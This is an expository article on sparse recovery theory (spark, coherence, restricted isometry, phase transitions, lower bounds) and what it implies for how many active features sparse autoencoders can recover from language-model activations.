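# Sparse recovery bounds and what they imply for sparse autoencoders

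## The shared problem: a few active features in too few dimensions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal activity of a larger one into parts that a person can interpret. When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. Single entries of this vector are often hard to interpret because one entry may respond to several unrelated things. The SAE expresses the whole vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French".

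Mathematicians had studied the same decomposition for other purposes. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, is the study of when one can recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. Dictionary learning is the study of how to find the directions themselves from examples. Both fields have theorems on how many directions can be in use at once before recovery fails, which are relevant to what an SAE can find.

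### One equation with too many solutions

Let y be an activation vector with d coordinates. The model behind all of this work is

y = Ax = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₘaₘ

The matrix A has m columns, one direction aᵢ for each feature, and xᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input. At most k of the xᵢ are nonzero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) suggest in *Sparse but Wrong* that the token "Canada" could be represented as a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", with every other feature at zero.

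If m is larger than d, the equation alone cannot determine x. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, as a worked example. The three vectors add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three strengths leaves y unchanged. The codes (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1), (0, −2, −2) and infinitely many others therefore all produce the activation 2a₁.

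Sparsity helps because only one code in that family has a single non-zero entry. In general, suppose two different codes, each with at most k non-zero entries, gave the same y. Their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and A would map it to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent, so at most one code with k or fewer non-zero entries can produce a given y. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the textbook version of this result.

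Any three vectors in the plane are linearly dependent, so the guarantee covers only k = 1. With two active features, recovery can fail. For example, 2a₁ + 2a₂ equals −2a₃, so the sparsest code uses only the third feature, which was not active. Forbidding negative strengths, as SAEs do, prevents this error. But it doesn't help when all three features are equally strong, because they then produce the zero vector, the same as an input with no active features.

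Uniqueness also doesn't provide a way to find the code. Trying every possible support (the set of active features) is infeasible at scale, since there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to pick 10 features out of 10,000. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, as *On the error of estimating the sparsest solution of underdetermined linear systems* (2011) notes, so practical methods need A to have some further property.

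### Superposition, and the difference between writing and reading

The superposition hypothesis is the reason to expect m to exceed d in a neural network. Under this hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, along directions that are not quite orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. One experiment trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was zero. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. Overlap between directions causes interference, in which an active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. Rare features are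 seldom active together, so interference falls as sparsity rises.

For larger networks the evidence is more indirect. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, added a vision model's representations of an elephant and a pink ball, and compared the sum with its representation of an image containing both. Over ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the raw pixels showed no such effect (p ≈ 0.88). This supports the additive form of the model, but doesn't establish that m exceeds d or that k is small. The model is also an approximation. y = Ax gives each feature a single line, but Shi and colleagues cite studies in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts span several dimensions.

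Discussions of linear features often merge two claims. One is that the network *writes* features linearly, so that y = Ax holds. The other is that one can *read* each feature linearly, by taking the inner product of y with some fixed vector. Elhage and colleagues listed easy reading as a benefit of linear representation, on the grounds that a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in one step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, pull the claims apart. They give each feature a representation vector aᵢ, which the network adds to the activation, and a probe vector bᵢ, which reads the feature back:

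⟨bᵢ, y⟩ = xᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + the sum over the other features j of xⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩

The last sum is the interference. Keeping it small only requires bᵢ to be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of the other features. The representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" can therefore overlap heavily, and both features can still be read perfectly if the cat probe is orthogonal to the happy vector and the happy probe to the cat vector. Garg and colleagues construct cases where a feature's own probe and representation vectors are nearly orthogonal, though this is impossible if all the vectors have length close to one.

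A representation can contain features that a linear readout recovers poorly. Shi and colleagues put two features in a single dimension, with y = x₁ − x₂, where each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however small p is. A readout that also clips negative values to zero recovers both features unless they are active together, so it explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01. A poor score for a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. Garg and colleagues also prove that linear readout requires more dimensions than the order of k log(m/k) that suffices when any decoder is allowed.

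### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns y into a vector z of n numbers called latents, and a decoder, which turns z back into an estimate ŷ of the activation. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, these are

z = σ(E(y − b) + c)

ŷ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Apart from the offset, the decoder is the model y = Ax again, with D in place of A and z in place of x, so the columns of D are the SAE's estimates of the feature directions. Each row of E works as a probe vector, so the encoder and decoder weights for the same latent can point in different directions without either being the "true" one. According to Garg and colleagues, this had caused some confusion.

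Training adjusts all four sets of parameters to make the following loss small over a large collection of activations:

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (a penalty on z)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards sparsity, and λ sets their relative weight. The main SAE designs differ in σ and in the penalty.

Sparse autoencoders originally used the ReLU for σ, which replaces negative values with zero, and added an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values. This penalty is easy to optimise, but it depends on how strongly latents activate as well as how many are active, so it biases every latent towards zero. Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and enlarging the decoder columns to match, without making the latents sparser, so researchers usually fix those columns at unit length.

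The ReLU can also let through false detections, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates. An encoder value is high when its feature is active, but interference can leave it slightly positive when the feature is absent, and the ReLU passes that small value on. A lower offset c would remove these false detections, but it would also subtract the same amount from every genuine one. The JumpReLU avoids this by giving each latent a separate threshold θ. It sets values below θ to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues combine it with a penalty applied directly to the number of non-zero latents. That count is flat almost everywhere and gives θ no gradient, so they estimate how the average loss responds to θ from the inputs whose encoder values fall close to it.

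TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input, setting the others to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one while the average number per input stays fixed.

### L0, k, m and n

L0 is the average number of non-zero latents per input. TopK and BatchTopK set it directly, while the other designs adjust it by tuning λ. L0 is a property of the SAE, as is the width n, which the researcher picks. The active count k and the feature count m are properties of the network under study.

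A synthetic test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso illustrates all four numbers. Their model has m = 5 features in d = 20 dimensions, so it involves no superposition. Each feature is active with probability 0.4, so k ranges from 0 to 5 across inputs and averages 2. They trained SAEs with n = 5 latents, one at an L0 of 2 and another at 1.8, which BatchTopK permits because L0 is an average. A theorem that covers every possible input would need k = 5 here, not k = 2, and this difference between the worst case and the average affects how the bounds apply.

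Nobody knows m or k for a real language model. We can't infer m from an SAE's width, because researchers choose the width, as Gao and colleagues did when they trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The width can also exceed the number of latents in use. About 7% of theirs never fired, and they cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

We can't infer k from good reconstruction either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, by having a latent for every possible activation, but would be "completely structureless and uninteresting". At the other extreme, reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches d. If the model y = Ax is right, the L0 that matches the network's own features is somewhere between these extremes. Much of the literature has nevertheless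 compared SAEs across a range of L0 values as if each were equally legitimate, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso dispute this practice.

### Finding the code and finding the dictionary

An SAE solves two problems at once, and different theorems apply to each. In *sparse inference*, the dictionary A is known and the task is to find x for a given y. A standard method runs a separate optimisation for each activation to find the x that minimises ‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁. In *dictionary learning*, A is also unknown and must be learned from many activations. Classical sparse coding alternates between updating the codes x with A fixed and updating A with the codes fixed.

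We can't learn anything about A from a single activation, because a dictionary with that activation as a column would reproduce it with one non-zero entry. A is constrained by having to represent a great many activations with the same m columns. Even then, A is unique only up to the order and scale of its columns, since reordering the columns along with their strengths, or doubling a column and halving its strengths, leaves every y unchanged.

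Even when an SAE's decoder has the right directions, the SAE may report the wrong features on a given input, because its encoder has only one linear map and one non-linearity to find them with. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised solution to sparse inference, meaning that it uses one learned function for every input instead of running a new optimisation each time. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. To separate this gap from errors in the dictionary, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, test encoders with the true dictionary supplied, as well as a hybrid that keeps a trained SAE's decoder but replaces its encoder with per-input optimisation.

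The terms used in the two fields correspond as follows. Several of the papers swap the meanings of d, m and n, so a formula copied from one to another can end up meaning the reverse.

| Compressed sensing and dictionary learning | Interpretability | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse signal, or code | Feature strengths on one input | x |
| Measurements | Activation vector | y |
| Number of measurements | Activation dimension | d |
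| Length of the signal | Feature count | m |
| Sparsity level | Active count | k |
| Measurement matrix, or true dictionary | The network's feature directions | A |
| Learned dictionary | SAE decoder | D |
| Recovery algorithm | SAE encoder | – |

### A matrix that nobody designed

The largest difference between the fields is in how the measurement matrix is obtained, which its row in the table doesn't show. An engineer who builds a compressed sensing system chooses A and can draw its entries at random, because random matrices have, with high probability, the properties that the recovery theorems require. In interpretability, the network's training has already fixed A. A theorem that *some* matrix allows recovery, or that most random ones do, doesn't establish that this particular one does. A matrix doesn't have to be random to qualify, as Shi and colleagues observe, but someone has to check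 that it has the required property, and for a real model the matrix itself is unknown.

Elhage and colleagues knew this when they drew the connection in 2022. Their toy network compresses sparse features into a smaller layer and is trained to restore them, which is close to a compressed sensing problem, but they listed four differences. Compressed sensing can use any optimisation procedure to recover the features, while the toy network has only one linear map and a ReLU. Compressed sensing measures sparsity by the number of non-zero entries, whereas they fixed the probability that each feature is zero. The theorems require a measurement matrix with suitable structure, but the toy network learns its own matrix and often ignores some features to make others easier to recover. Their features also differ in importance, so training may make one less accurate to improve another.

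They argued that the toy network is a weaker recovery method than compressed sensing, so it needs at least as many dimensions. A lower bound on d for compressed sensing therefore gives an upper bound on superposition in the network. Their formal version assumes that the learned matrix nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector (the restricted isometry property) and that the network recovers every k-sparse input to within a small error.

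The bound allows the number of features m to be exponential in d only if k stays fixed as m grows. If each feature is active with a fixed probability p, then k grows in proportion to m, and d must be at least of order m × p × log(1/p). The number of features is then at most proportional to d, with a multiplier that increases as features become rarer. Which case fits a language model depends on whether having more features also means that more of them are active on each word.

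Elhage and colleagues also described the reverse task, extracting the features of a trained network, as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, but an enormous one in which the number of features is unknown. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces the development of SAEs for language models to this borrowing from compressed sensing and dictionary learning.

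## Theorems on recovery when the feature directions are known

The theorems in this section assume that the true dictionary A is known and that only the code x behind an activation y must be found. They describe a best case for SAEs, because SAE training must find the directions as well. The theorems require different things of A and of the algorithm, so the number of active features they allow varies greatly.

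To illustrate the differences, let d = 4,096, the activation dimension of the 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, and let m be one million, a value chosen only as an example.

### When only one sparse code fits

A matrix's *spark* is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. The condition for a unique k-sparse code, that every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, is therefore equivalent to the spark being greater than 2k.

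The spark condition is necessary as well as sufficient for uniqueness. If some nontrivial combination of 2k or fewer columns adds up to zero, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) set both directions as an exercise in *Mathematics of Data Science*.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and k can be at most d/2. Random directions reach this maximum, because if the entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution (a Gaussian matrix), every set of d columns is independent with probability one. In the example, this allows k = 2,048. Foucart, Pajor and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Gelfand widths of ℓ_p-balls for 0&lt;p≤1* that exact recovery of every k-sparse code by any method requires d ≥ 2k, so no decoder can allow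 a larger k.

This limit doesn't depend on the feature count m, so a network with a billion features would be allowed the same 2,048 active ones. That suggests the condition leaves out something important. It ignores the computation needed to find the unique code, a task that *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) calls "daunting". It also ignores noise. Two codes can produce activations that differ so little that a slight disturbance makes them indistinguishable.

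Spark can also be low when the features are recovered well. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored four features as two opposite pairs. Two opposite columns are linearly dependent, so the dictionary's spark is 2 and the theorem guarantees nothing, even for k = 1. The network still recovered the features well, but they were never negative, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

### Coherence and two practical algorithms

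Instead of searching for the sparsest code, basis pursuit finds the code z with the smallest ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, among all codes satisfying Az = y. This problem is easier because it is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The per-input optimisation with a squared error and a penalty λ is similar but doesn't require Az to match y exactly.

Whether basis pursuit recovers the code x depends on the vectors v that A maps to zero, since any competing code has the form x + v. Adding v can lower the sum of absolute values only if much of v's weight is on the support of x, where it can cancel existing entries. The null space property, as Bandeira and colleagues call it, requires that for every non-zero v with Av = 0, the absolute values of any k entries of v sum to less than half of ‖v‖₁. If A has this property, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse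 code exactly.

Coherence gives a simple way to check this. The coherence μ of a dictionary with unit-length columns is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. Suppose Av = 0. Then vᵢaᵢ equals minus the sum of the other terms vⱼaⱼ, and taking the inner product with aᵢ gives

|vᵢ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|), and so |vᵢ| ≤ ‖v‖₁ · μ/(1 + μ)

Any k entries together therefore hold at most kμ/(1 + μ) of the total, which is less than half when

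k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The same condition is enough for orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds the support one feature at a time. It picks the column with the largest absolute inner product with y, finds the best fit to y using the columns chosen so far, subtracts that fit from y, and repeats with the remainder.

To see why the condition works here, let M be the largest absolute strength among the k active features. That feature's column has an absolute inner product with y of at least M − (k − 1)μM, because each of the other active features interferes by at most μM. An inactive column has an absolute inner product with y of at most kμM. The first bound is larger whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, so the method starts with a column in the support. The remainder after subtraction is still a combination of the same k columns, so the same argument applies at every step, and after at most k steps the method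 has recovered the whole code.

### Why coherence stops near the square root of d

With more columns than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives the minimum. Consider the m × m matrix AᵀA, which holds all the inner products between columns. Its diagonal entries equal 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which makes it at least m²/d. That sum is also the sum of all the squared inner products. Removing the m diagonal entries and averaging over the remaining m(m − 1) gives

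μ² ≥ (m − d)/(d(m − 1))

When m is much larger than d, the right-hand side is close to 1/d, so coherence cannot be much below 1/√d and the condition on k allows at most about √d/2 active features. In the example, μ is at least 0.0156 and k is at most 32. The bound is nearly attainable in some settings. Bandeira and colleagues describe families of d² + d complex vectors, for prime d, whose coherence is exactly 1/√d.

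A random dictionary of this size has a weaker guarantee, about k = 5, because the largest overlap among its 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of directions is typically about 0.11.

A limit of 5 or 32 reflects the method of proof more than how many active features can actually be recovered. The proof assumes that every active feature interferes as strongly as the worst pair in the dictionary, and that all the interference adds up in the same direction. Neither is likely when most pairs overlap far less than the worst one. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the Welch bound restricts what a coherence certificate can prove, while other properties of the same matrix can certify larger k.

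### The restricted isometry property

The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole sets of columns instead of pairs. A matrix has this property at sparsity k with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most k non-zero entries. The smallest δ that works is written δₖ. At sparsity 2k, the RIP is a quantitative version of the spark condition. Spark only prevents A from mapping the difference between two k-sparse codes to zero, while the RIP prevents A from shrinking that difference by much, so different codes stay well apart.

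Bandeira and colleagues prove that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code exactly if the restricted isometry constant δ₂ₖ is below 1/3. Foucart and colleagues use a version that requires only δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A bound on the coherence μ implies a weak form of the RIP, since δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ, but recovery guarantees derived this way are still subject to the square-root limit on k.

Random matrices go far beyond that limit. There is a constant C such that a Gaussian matrix, suitably scaled, has the RIP with high probability as soon as

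d ≥ C · k log(m/k)

The logarithm comes from counting supports. For a single set of k columns, the probability that a random matrix badly distorts lengths is exponentially small in d. There are at most (em/k)ᵏ such sets, where e ≈ 2.718, and the matrix must avoid bad distortion on all of them. It is likely to do so when d is larger than a constant multiple of k log(em/k), the logarithm of this bound. The required d therefore grows roughly in proportion to k, whereas the coherence argument needed d to grow as k².

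This theorem doesn't give a value for C, so it can't produce a number for the example. A different argument does. Basis pursuit fails on a code x only if A maps to zero some direction along which ‖x‖₁ doesn't increase. These directions form a cone, and the vectors that a Gaussian matrix maps to zero form a randomly oriented subspace. Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2010), in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*, measure the size of the cone and show that the subspace is likely to miss it when d is at least about

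2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4

*Compressed Sensing with Prior Information* (2014) gives a slightly more conservative bound, which ends in 7k/5 + 1. For d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, the largest k is 227 under the first formula and 225 under the second. Using only the leading term, 2k ln(m/k) = d, gives k = 246.

### Noise, weak features and the matching lower bound

Real activations don't satisfy y = Ax exactly with a k-sparse x. Some features may be very weakly active, and part of the activation may not come from features at all. A *stable* decoder has to cope with the first problem. Its estimate x̂ must satisfy

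‖x − x̂‖₁ ≤ C · (the total strength of all features except the k strongest)

for every x, whether or not it is sparse. The RIP provides this guarantee as well as exact recovery. For error in y itself, Chandrasekaran and colleagues replace the requirement Az = y with ‖y − Az‖ ≤ η, where η is a bound on the size of the error. The resulting mistake in x is then at most proportional to η. *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) finds that noisy Gaussian measurements need the same order of dimensions, 2k ln(m/k).

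The guarantee can be weak when a network has very many features and the inactive ones are close to zero but not exactly zero. Suppose 200 features are active at strength 1 and each of the other 999,800 has a strength of 0.001. The strengths of the inactive features add up to about 1,000, five times the total for the active ones, so an error bound proportional to that sum is useless.

Requiring stability also makes the logarithm necessary. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues proved in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) that any stable scheme needs d to be at least of order k log(m/k). The bound holds even if the scheme draws A at random and succeeds on each x with probability only 3/4. It also applies to decoders with unlimited computing power, as *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) stresses, so a deeper encoder can't get around it.

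The proof for a fixed matrix is a packing argument. It starts with a large collection of codes, each with k entries equal to 1, such that any two differ in at least k places. The logarithm of the collection's size can be of order k log(m/k). Each code is the center of a small ball of slightly disturbed versions. A stable decoder must recover roughly the right code from the activation of any disturbed version, so A can't map points from two different balls to the same activation. The images of the balls therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one larger image of the same shape in d dimensions. If the larger image is a constant factor wider than each small one, the number it can hold is at most exponential in d. Taking logarithms shows that d must be at least of order k log(m/k).

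The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but the proved constants are far apart. In the example, the explicit formula of Do Ba and colleagues permits k = 2,400 for any choice of C, which is weaker than the elementary limit of 2,048. Foucart and colleagues also prove a lower bound with explicit constants, for basis pursuit, but it is weaker still at these sizes. The theorems establish that d must grow like k log(m/k), but they don't rule out a stable decoder that handles 1,000 active features in 4,096 dimensions.

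The logarithm in the lower bound relies on disturbances that can be chosen to do the most damage. Do Ba and colleagues show that if the faint part of the code is instead random and spread evenly over all the features, a number of dimensions proportional to k is enough to identify the codes in their packing.

### Phase transitions and the meaning of "with high probability"

Simulations of basis pursuit show a sudden change from success to failure. Bandeira and colleagues fixed m at 100 and varied d and k, drawing 50 random Gaussian matrices and sparse codes for each setting. They counted a trial as a success if the relative error was below 10⁻⁵. Almost every trial succeeded on one side of a curve and almost every trial failed on the other, with a narrow band in between.

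Donoho and Tanner located this curve for m much larger than d. The codes with ‖x‖₁ ≤ 1 form a many-sided solid, and each of its faces corresponds to one support with one pattern of signs. Multiplying by A projects the solid into d dimensions, where some faces end up in the interior. Basis pursuit recovers a code if and only if its face stays on the surface. For large Gaussian matrices, a typical face stays on the surface if d is above 2k ln(m/d) and ends up in the interior if d is below it. The denominator inside the logarithm is now d instead of k, which makes the requirement less strict. In the example, the transition is at about k = 370.

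Keeping *every* face on the surface is harder. Donoho and Tanner's sufficient condition is that d exceeds 2e · k ln(m/(d√π)), which allows k up to about 150 in the example. The formula is a limiting one, and the true threshold for k is slightly lower at finite sizes.

These results use "with high probability" in different senses. In the RIP theorem, only the draw of A is random. Once a matrix has the property, every k-sparse code can be recovered. The figure of 227 comes from fixing one code and then drawing the matrix, so a given matrix may fail on some other code. The figure of 370 means that, for a given matrix, recovery succeeds for nearly all supports and sign patterns, weighted equally.

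None of these probabilities is over the inputs that a language model receives. A trained network has one dictionary, and its features don't combine at random. In the "Canada" example of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the features for "country" and "North America" are active together because of what they mean. If related features also have similar directions, the supports that occur most often could be among the hardest to recover. Bandeira and colleagues raise a similar concern about images, where the large coefficients cluster along edges, and say that a random support is in general difficult to justify for real signals. This is a reason to prefer the guarantees that cover every support, even though they hold only for smaller k.

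### The example in numbers

| Guarantee | Condition | Largest k | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique code, found by exhaustive search | 2k ≤ d | 2,048 | Any d columns independent, no noise |
| Basis pursuit, most supports | 2k ln(m/d) = d | about 370 | Gaussian A, limit of large sizes |
| Basis pursuit, leading term only | 2k ln(m/k) = d | 246 | Gaussian A, smaller term dropped |
| Basis pursuit, one fixed code | 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4 = d | 227 | Gaussian A |
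| Basis pursuit, every support | 2e · k ln(m/(d√π)) = d | about 150 | Gaussian A, limit of large sizes |
| Coherence, best conceivable dictionary | k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 | 32 | μ equal to the Welch bound |
| Coherence, random dictionary | k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 | about 5 | μ ≈ 0.11 |

For per-input inference, a reasonable working figure for k is roughly 250, or about 16 dimensions per active feature. This is slightly above what the formula with all its terms supports for a fixed code, and well below the point where basis pursuit usually fails. The figure doesn't depend heavily on the guess for m. The same equation gives about 365 for 100,000 features and about 190 for ten million.

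The factor of 2 in these formulas is proved for Gaussian matrices, not fitted to simulations or to a neural network. The proof of the RIP theorem shows only that some value of its constant C works. Papers on interpretability often quote the bound in this second form, and the missing constant then substantially affects the number it gives.

Klindt and colleagues, for example, plot the combinations of feature count and active count for which compressed sensing predicts recovery, at the embedding sizes of word2vec, CLIP and LLaMA. The boundary in their plot is d = k log(m/k), and they note in the caption that it omits constant factors. With natural logarithms, d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, the boundary is at k = 545, which is more than twice the working figure and well past the transition at 370. An activation with 450 active features would fall inside the plot's recoverable region, but basis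 pursuit would typically fail on it even with an ideal random dictionary.

The formula is even worse when m is only a few times larger than d. For a fixed m, k ln(m/k) never exceeds m/e. With 10,000 features that maximum is about 3,680, which is less than d = 4,096, so the formula taken literally implies recovery for any number of active features, including all 10,000. The elementary limit of 2,048 active features rules this out. The plot fairly illustrates how the requirement scales when codes are very sparse, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular SAE is inside the recoverable region.

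### Why nobody can certify a large trained dictionary

Even if we treat the decoder of a trained SAE as the true dictionary, it is hard to check whether it has the RIP. Bandeira and colleagues note that this check is NP-hard in general. Certifying recovery by brute force for only k = 10 would require examining every set of 20 columns, and a million columns contain about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ such sets, far too many to check. A computer can calculate coherence, which requires comparing only pairs of columns, but coherence can't certify recovery for more than 32 active features here.

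Proving that a specific matrix has the RIP at large k is hard even for mathematicians who are free to design the matrix. Random matrices nearly always have the property, but according to Bandeira and colleagues, only one known explicit construction has been proved, without further assumptions, to have it for k above the square root of d. That construction exceeds the square root only by a factor of a very small power of d.

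Showing that a dictionary lacks the property can be easy. For unit-length columns, δ at sparsity 2 equals the coherence, and δ can't decrease as the sparsity level rises. A single pair of columns with an inner product of 0.5 therefore violates both the 1/3 and the 0.41 requirement for every k. Two closely related features could easily overlap this much. Recovery could still succeed, because the RIP is sufficient but not necessary, and a code that uses neither feature may be just as easy to recover as it would be without the overlap. But the theorem wouldn't apply to any code, and a researcher would have to test recovery on sample inputs instead.

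Such a check would also test the SAE's dictionary rather than the network's. If the SAE has merged two features or missed a thousand, its decoder could pass even though the true A fails.

### What non-negative codes change

Most of the theorems above allow features to have negative strengths, but SAE latents are never negative. When the true code is non-negative, adding the constraint z ≥ 0 to basis pursuit can only help recovery, because it rules out many competing codes but not the true one.

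How much non-negativity helps depends on the ratio of d to m. Donoho and Tanner calculated recovery thresholds for signed and non-negative codes with Gaussian matrices. When d is half of m, basis pursuit recovers most signed codes up to k = 0.385d and most non-negative ones up to 0.558d. For recovery of every code, the thresholds are 0.089d and 0.134d. When d is a tiny fraction of m, the thresholds for most codes are the same to first order, so the threshold in the example stays at about 370. For recovery of every code, the limiting formula gives about 180 in the example instead of about 150. Researchers expect networks to have many more features than dimensions, so non-negativity helps little when the dictionary is random.

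Non-negativity can help far more when training has adapted the dictionary to it. A ReLU can read two non-negative features stored in opposite directions unless both are active, although the theorems for signed codes give no guarantee for such pairs because their coherence is 1. Shi and colleagues show that a ReLU also exactly recovers any single active feature, whatever its strength, when three features are stored in directions 120 degrees apart. A network can therefore use arrangements for which the signed theorems give no guarantee, but recovery fails for certain combinations of active features.

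Non-negativity also conflicts with an assumption behind one way of avoiding the square-root limit. Bandeira and colleagues quote a theorem in which low coherence is enough for recovery with d of order k log m, if the support and the signs of the strengths (or their phases, for complex numbers) are random. Random signs make the interference from different features partly cancel, so it grows much more slowly than in the worst case. SAE latents all have the same sign, so any cancellation has to come from the directions themselves, with positive overlaps between some features offsetting negative overlaps between others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained network arranges them that way.

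## Theorems on one-pass encoders that must handle every input

The working figure of roughly 250 active features in the running example (d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000) assumes basis pursuit, a form of per-input inference. A standard SAE uses a one-pass encoder instead. If such an encoder has to work on every k-sparse code, exact recovery is impossible even when its designer knows the true dictionary, and approximate recovery needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k².

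### Why exact recovery is impossible

O'Neill and colleagues prove that when m is larger than d and k is at least two, no one-pass encoder can recover every k-sparse code exactly. The proof compares inputs with one active feature to inputs with two.

Let E be the encoder matrix, with one row per feature. We ignore the offsets for now, so before the non-linearity the latents equal Ey = EAx. Let G = EA, an m × m matrix whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the response of latent i to feature j at strength 1. The off-diagonal entries therefore measure interference. Suppose the encoder works, meaning that ReLU(Gx) = x for every non-negative code x with at most two active features.

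First suppose that only feature j is active, at strength 1. Latent j must equal 1, so Gⱼⱼ = 1. Every other latent i must equal 0, which with a ReLU only requires Gᵢⱼ ≤ 0.

Now let features i and j both be active at strength 1. The map is linear, so latent i has the value Gᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ = 1 + Gᵢⱼ. This value must equal 1, so Gᵢⱼ = 0. The ReLU can remove negative interference when feature i is inactive, but it doesn't change positive values, so it can't correct the value of an active feature.

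The same argument applies to every pair, so G must be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But G is the product of an m × d matrix and a d × m matrix, so its rank is at most d. If m is larger than d, this is a contradiction, and the encoder can't exist.

Inputs with a single active feature don't produce the contradiction, which is why a ReLU can exactly read whichever feature is active when three features are represented as directions in a plane.

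The original theorem also assumes that A has the restricted isometry property and that d is at least k log(m/k). The proof by contradiction uses neither assumption. They are included to ensure that some other method could recover the codes, so that the failure can be attributed to the encoder. The second assumption can't ensure this by itself because it omits the constant factor.

### What the theorem leaves open

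The theorem applies to one-layer encoders that must return exact values for all k-sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier proofs of successful recovery by ReLU autoencoders don't contradict it. Those proofs assume randomly distributed codes and require success only on most of them. The rank argument also doesn't apply to encoders with more layers or several rounds of correction, because they can refine the first estimate.

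The theorem also does not give the size of the amortisation gap, which can be tiny. Take 4,097 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with an inner product of −1/4,096 between every pair. If each latent reads its feature using that feature's own direction, two active features of strength 1 are both read as 0.99976. The theorem applies here just as it does to a million features, but the error is negligible. The size of the gap in practice has to be measured, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a gap that persists even where compressed sensing guarantees recovery.

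### Biases, other activation functions and support-only recovery

O'Neill and colleagues state that the theorem extends to encoders with biases, and a small change to the proof confirms it. Suppose latent i computes ReLU((Gx)ᵢ + cᵢ), where cᵢ is the bias. When feature i is active alone at strength s, the output must be s, so Gᵢᵢs + cᵢ = s. This equation can hold for different values of s only if Gᵢᵢ = 1 and cᵢ = 0.

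If every feature is either 0 or 1, the bias can be non-zero, but G is still a diagonal matrix of rank m. Latent i must have the same value whether or not feature j is active alongside feature i, so Gᵢⱼ = 0 for j ≠ i. The latent must also be off when no feature is active, so cᵢ ≤ 0 and Gᵢᵢ = 1 − cᵢ ≥ 1.

Changing the activation function to JumpReLU or TopK makes no difference when feature strengths vary. Neither corrects the values it lets through, so an active feature's value must already be free of interference before the activation function is applied. A wider SAE doesn't help either if each feature still needs one latent that represents its strength, because the proof applies to those m latents alone.

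The result still holds when codes are restricted to be non-negative, because the proof uses only non-negative codes. Signed codes are harder for a ReLU encoder. If a feature can be positive or negative, its latent outputs zero for one of the two signs, so the encoder fails with just one active feature.

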